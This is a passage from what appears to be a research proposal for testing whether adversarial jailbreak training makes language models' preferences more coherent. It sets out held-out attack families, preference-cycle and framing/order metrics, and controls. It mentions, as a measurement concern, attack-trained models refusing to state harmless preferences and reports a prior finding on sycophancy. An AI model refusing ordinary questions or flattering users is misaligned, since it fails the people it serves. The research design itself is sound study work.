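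The researchers must leave some attack families out of the training to check how far the change in refusals extends. For example, they could train on machine-written rewrites and strings found by search, then test with human multi-turn attacks developed against each trained copy. This check is necessary because we would learn nothing about preferences from adversarial training that failed. In the study by Gautam and colleagues, jailbreak training appeared to reduce sycophancy but did not clearly reduce jailbreaks, which makes the result hard to interpret.

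The preference questions should have nothing to do with refusal. Fifty options, such as holidays, household goods and ways to spend an afternoon, give 1,225 pairs. With both orders and four wordings, that makes 9,800 prompts for each copy. Since the weights are open, one pass per prompt gives the exact probability of each letter, without any sampling. Researchers could then make four measurements:

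- **Cycles.** The share of the 19,600 triples in which the majority choices form a loop.
- **Shortfalls from strong stochastic transitivity.** These reveal inconsistencies that fall short of a loop.
- **Framing reversals.** The share of choices that flip when an equivalent description replaces the original, such as a 10% chance of delay instead of a 90% chance of arriving on time.
- **Order effects.** The share of choices that flip when the options swap places, recorded before any averaging.

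The number of cycles among majority choices doesn't depend on how firmly a model chooses. If a model starts choosing more firmly without changing its ranking, its sampled replies will contain fewer cycles, but its majority choices will stay the same. For the other measurements, researchers should report how firm the choices were, and compare framing and order effects with the effect of a known improvement, such as an extra $10.

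The starting model should also have enough cycles for a decrease to be visible. If 1% of the triples were cyclic, there would be 196 cycles, but many would share a pair, so a single changed preference could remove several at once. A smaller model, or options of similar value, would leave more room for improvement.

A few questions should have obvious answers, such as whether the model would rather receive $500,000 or $10. A copy that had learned to pick whichever option comes first alphabetically would show no cycles or order effects, and only questions like these would expose it. Attack-trained copies might also refuse to state a preference, so the researchers should count refusals separately instead of dropping them.

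If training against attacks makes preferences more coherent, cycles and reversals should drop more in the attack-trained copy than in the refusal-trained one. An equal drop in both would mean that practice at refusing caused it, and a drop that also appeared in the chat-trained copy would suggest that fine-tuning in general did.

The researchers could also test Bales's weaker claim, that pressure improves coherence mainly in situations like those where the exploitation happens. They would need a second set of questions closer to the attacks, such as which of two borderline requests the model would rather answer. If the claim is right, the number of cycles should fall most for these questions, less for choices about money or trade, and least for choices about holidays.
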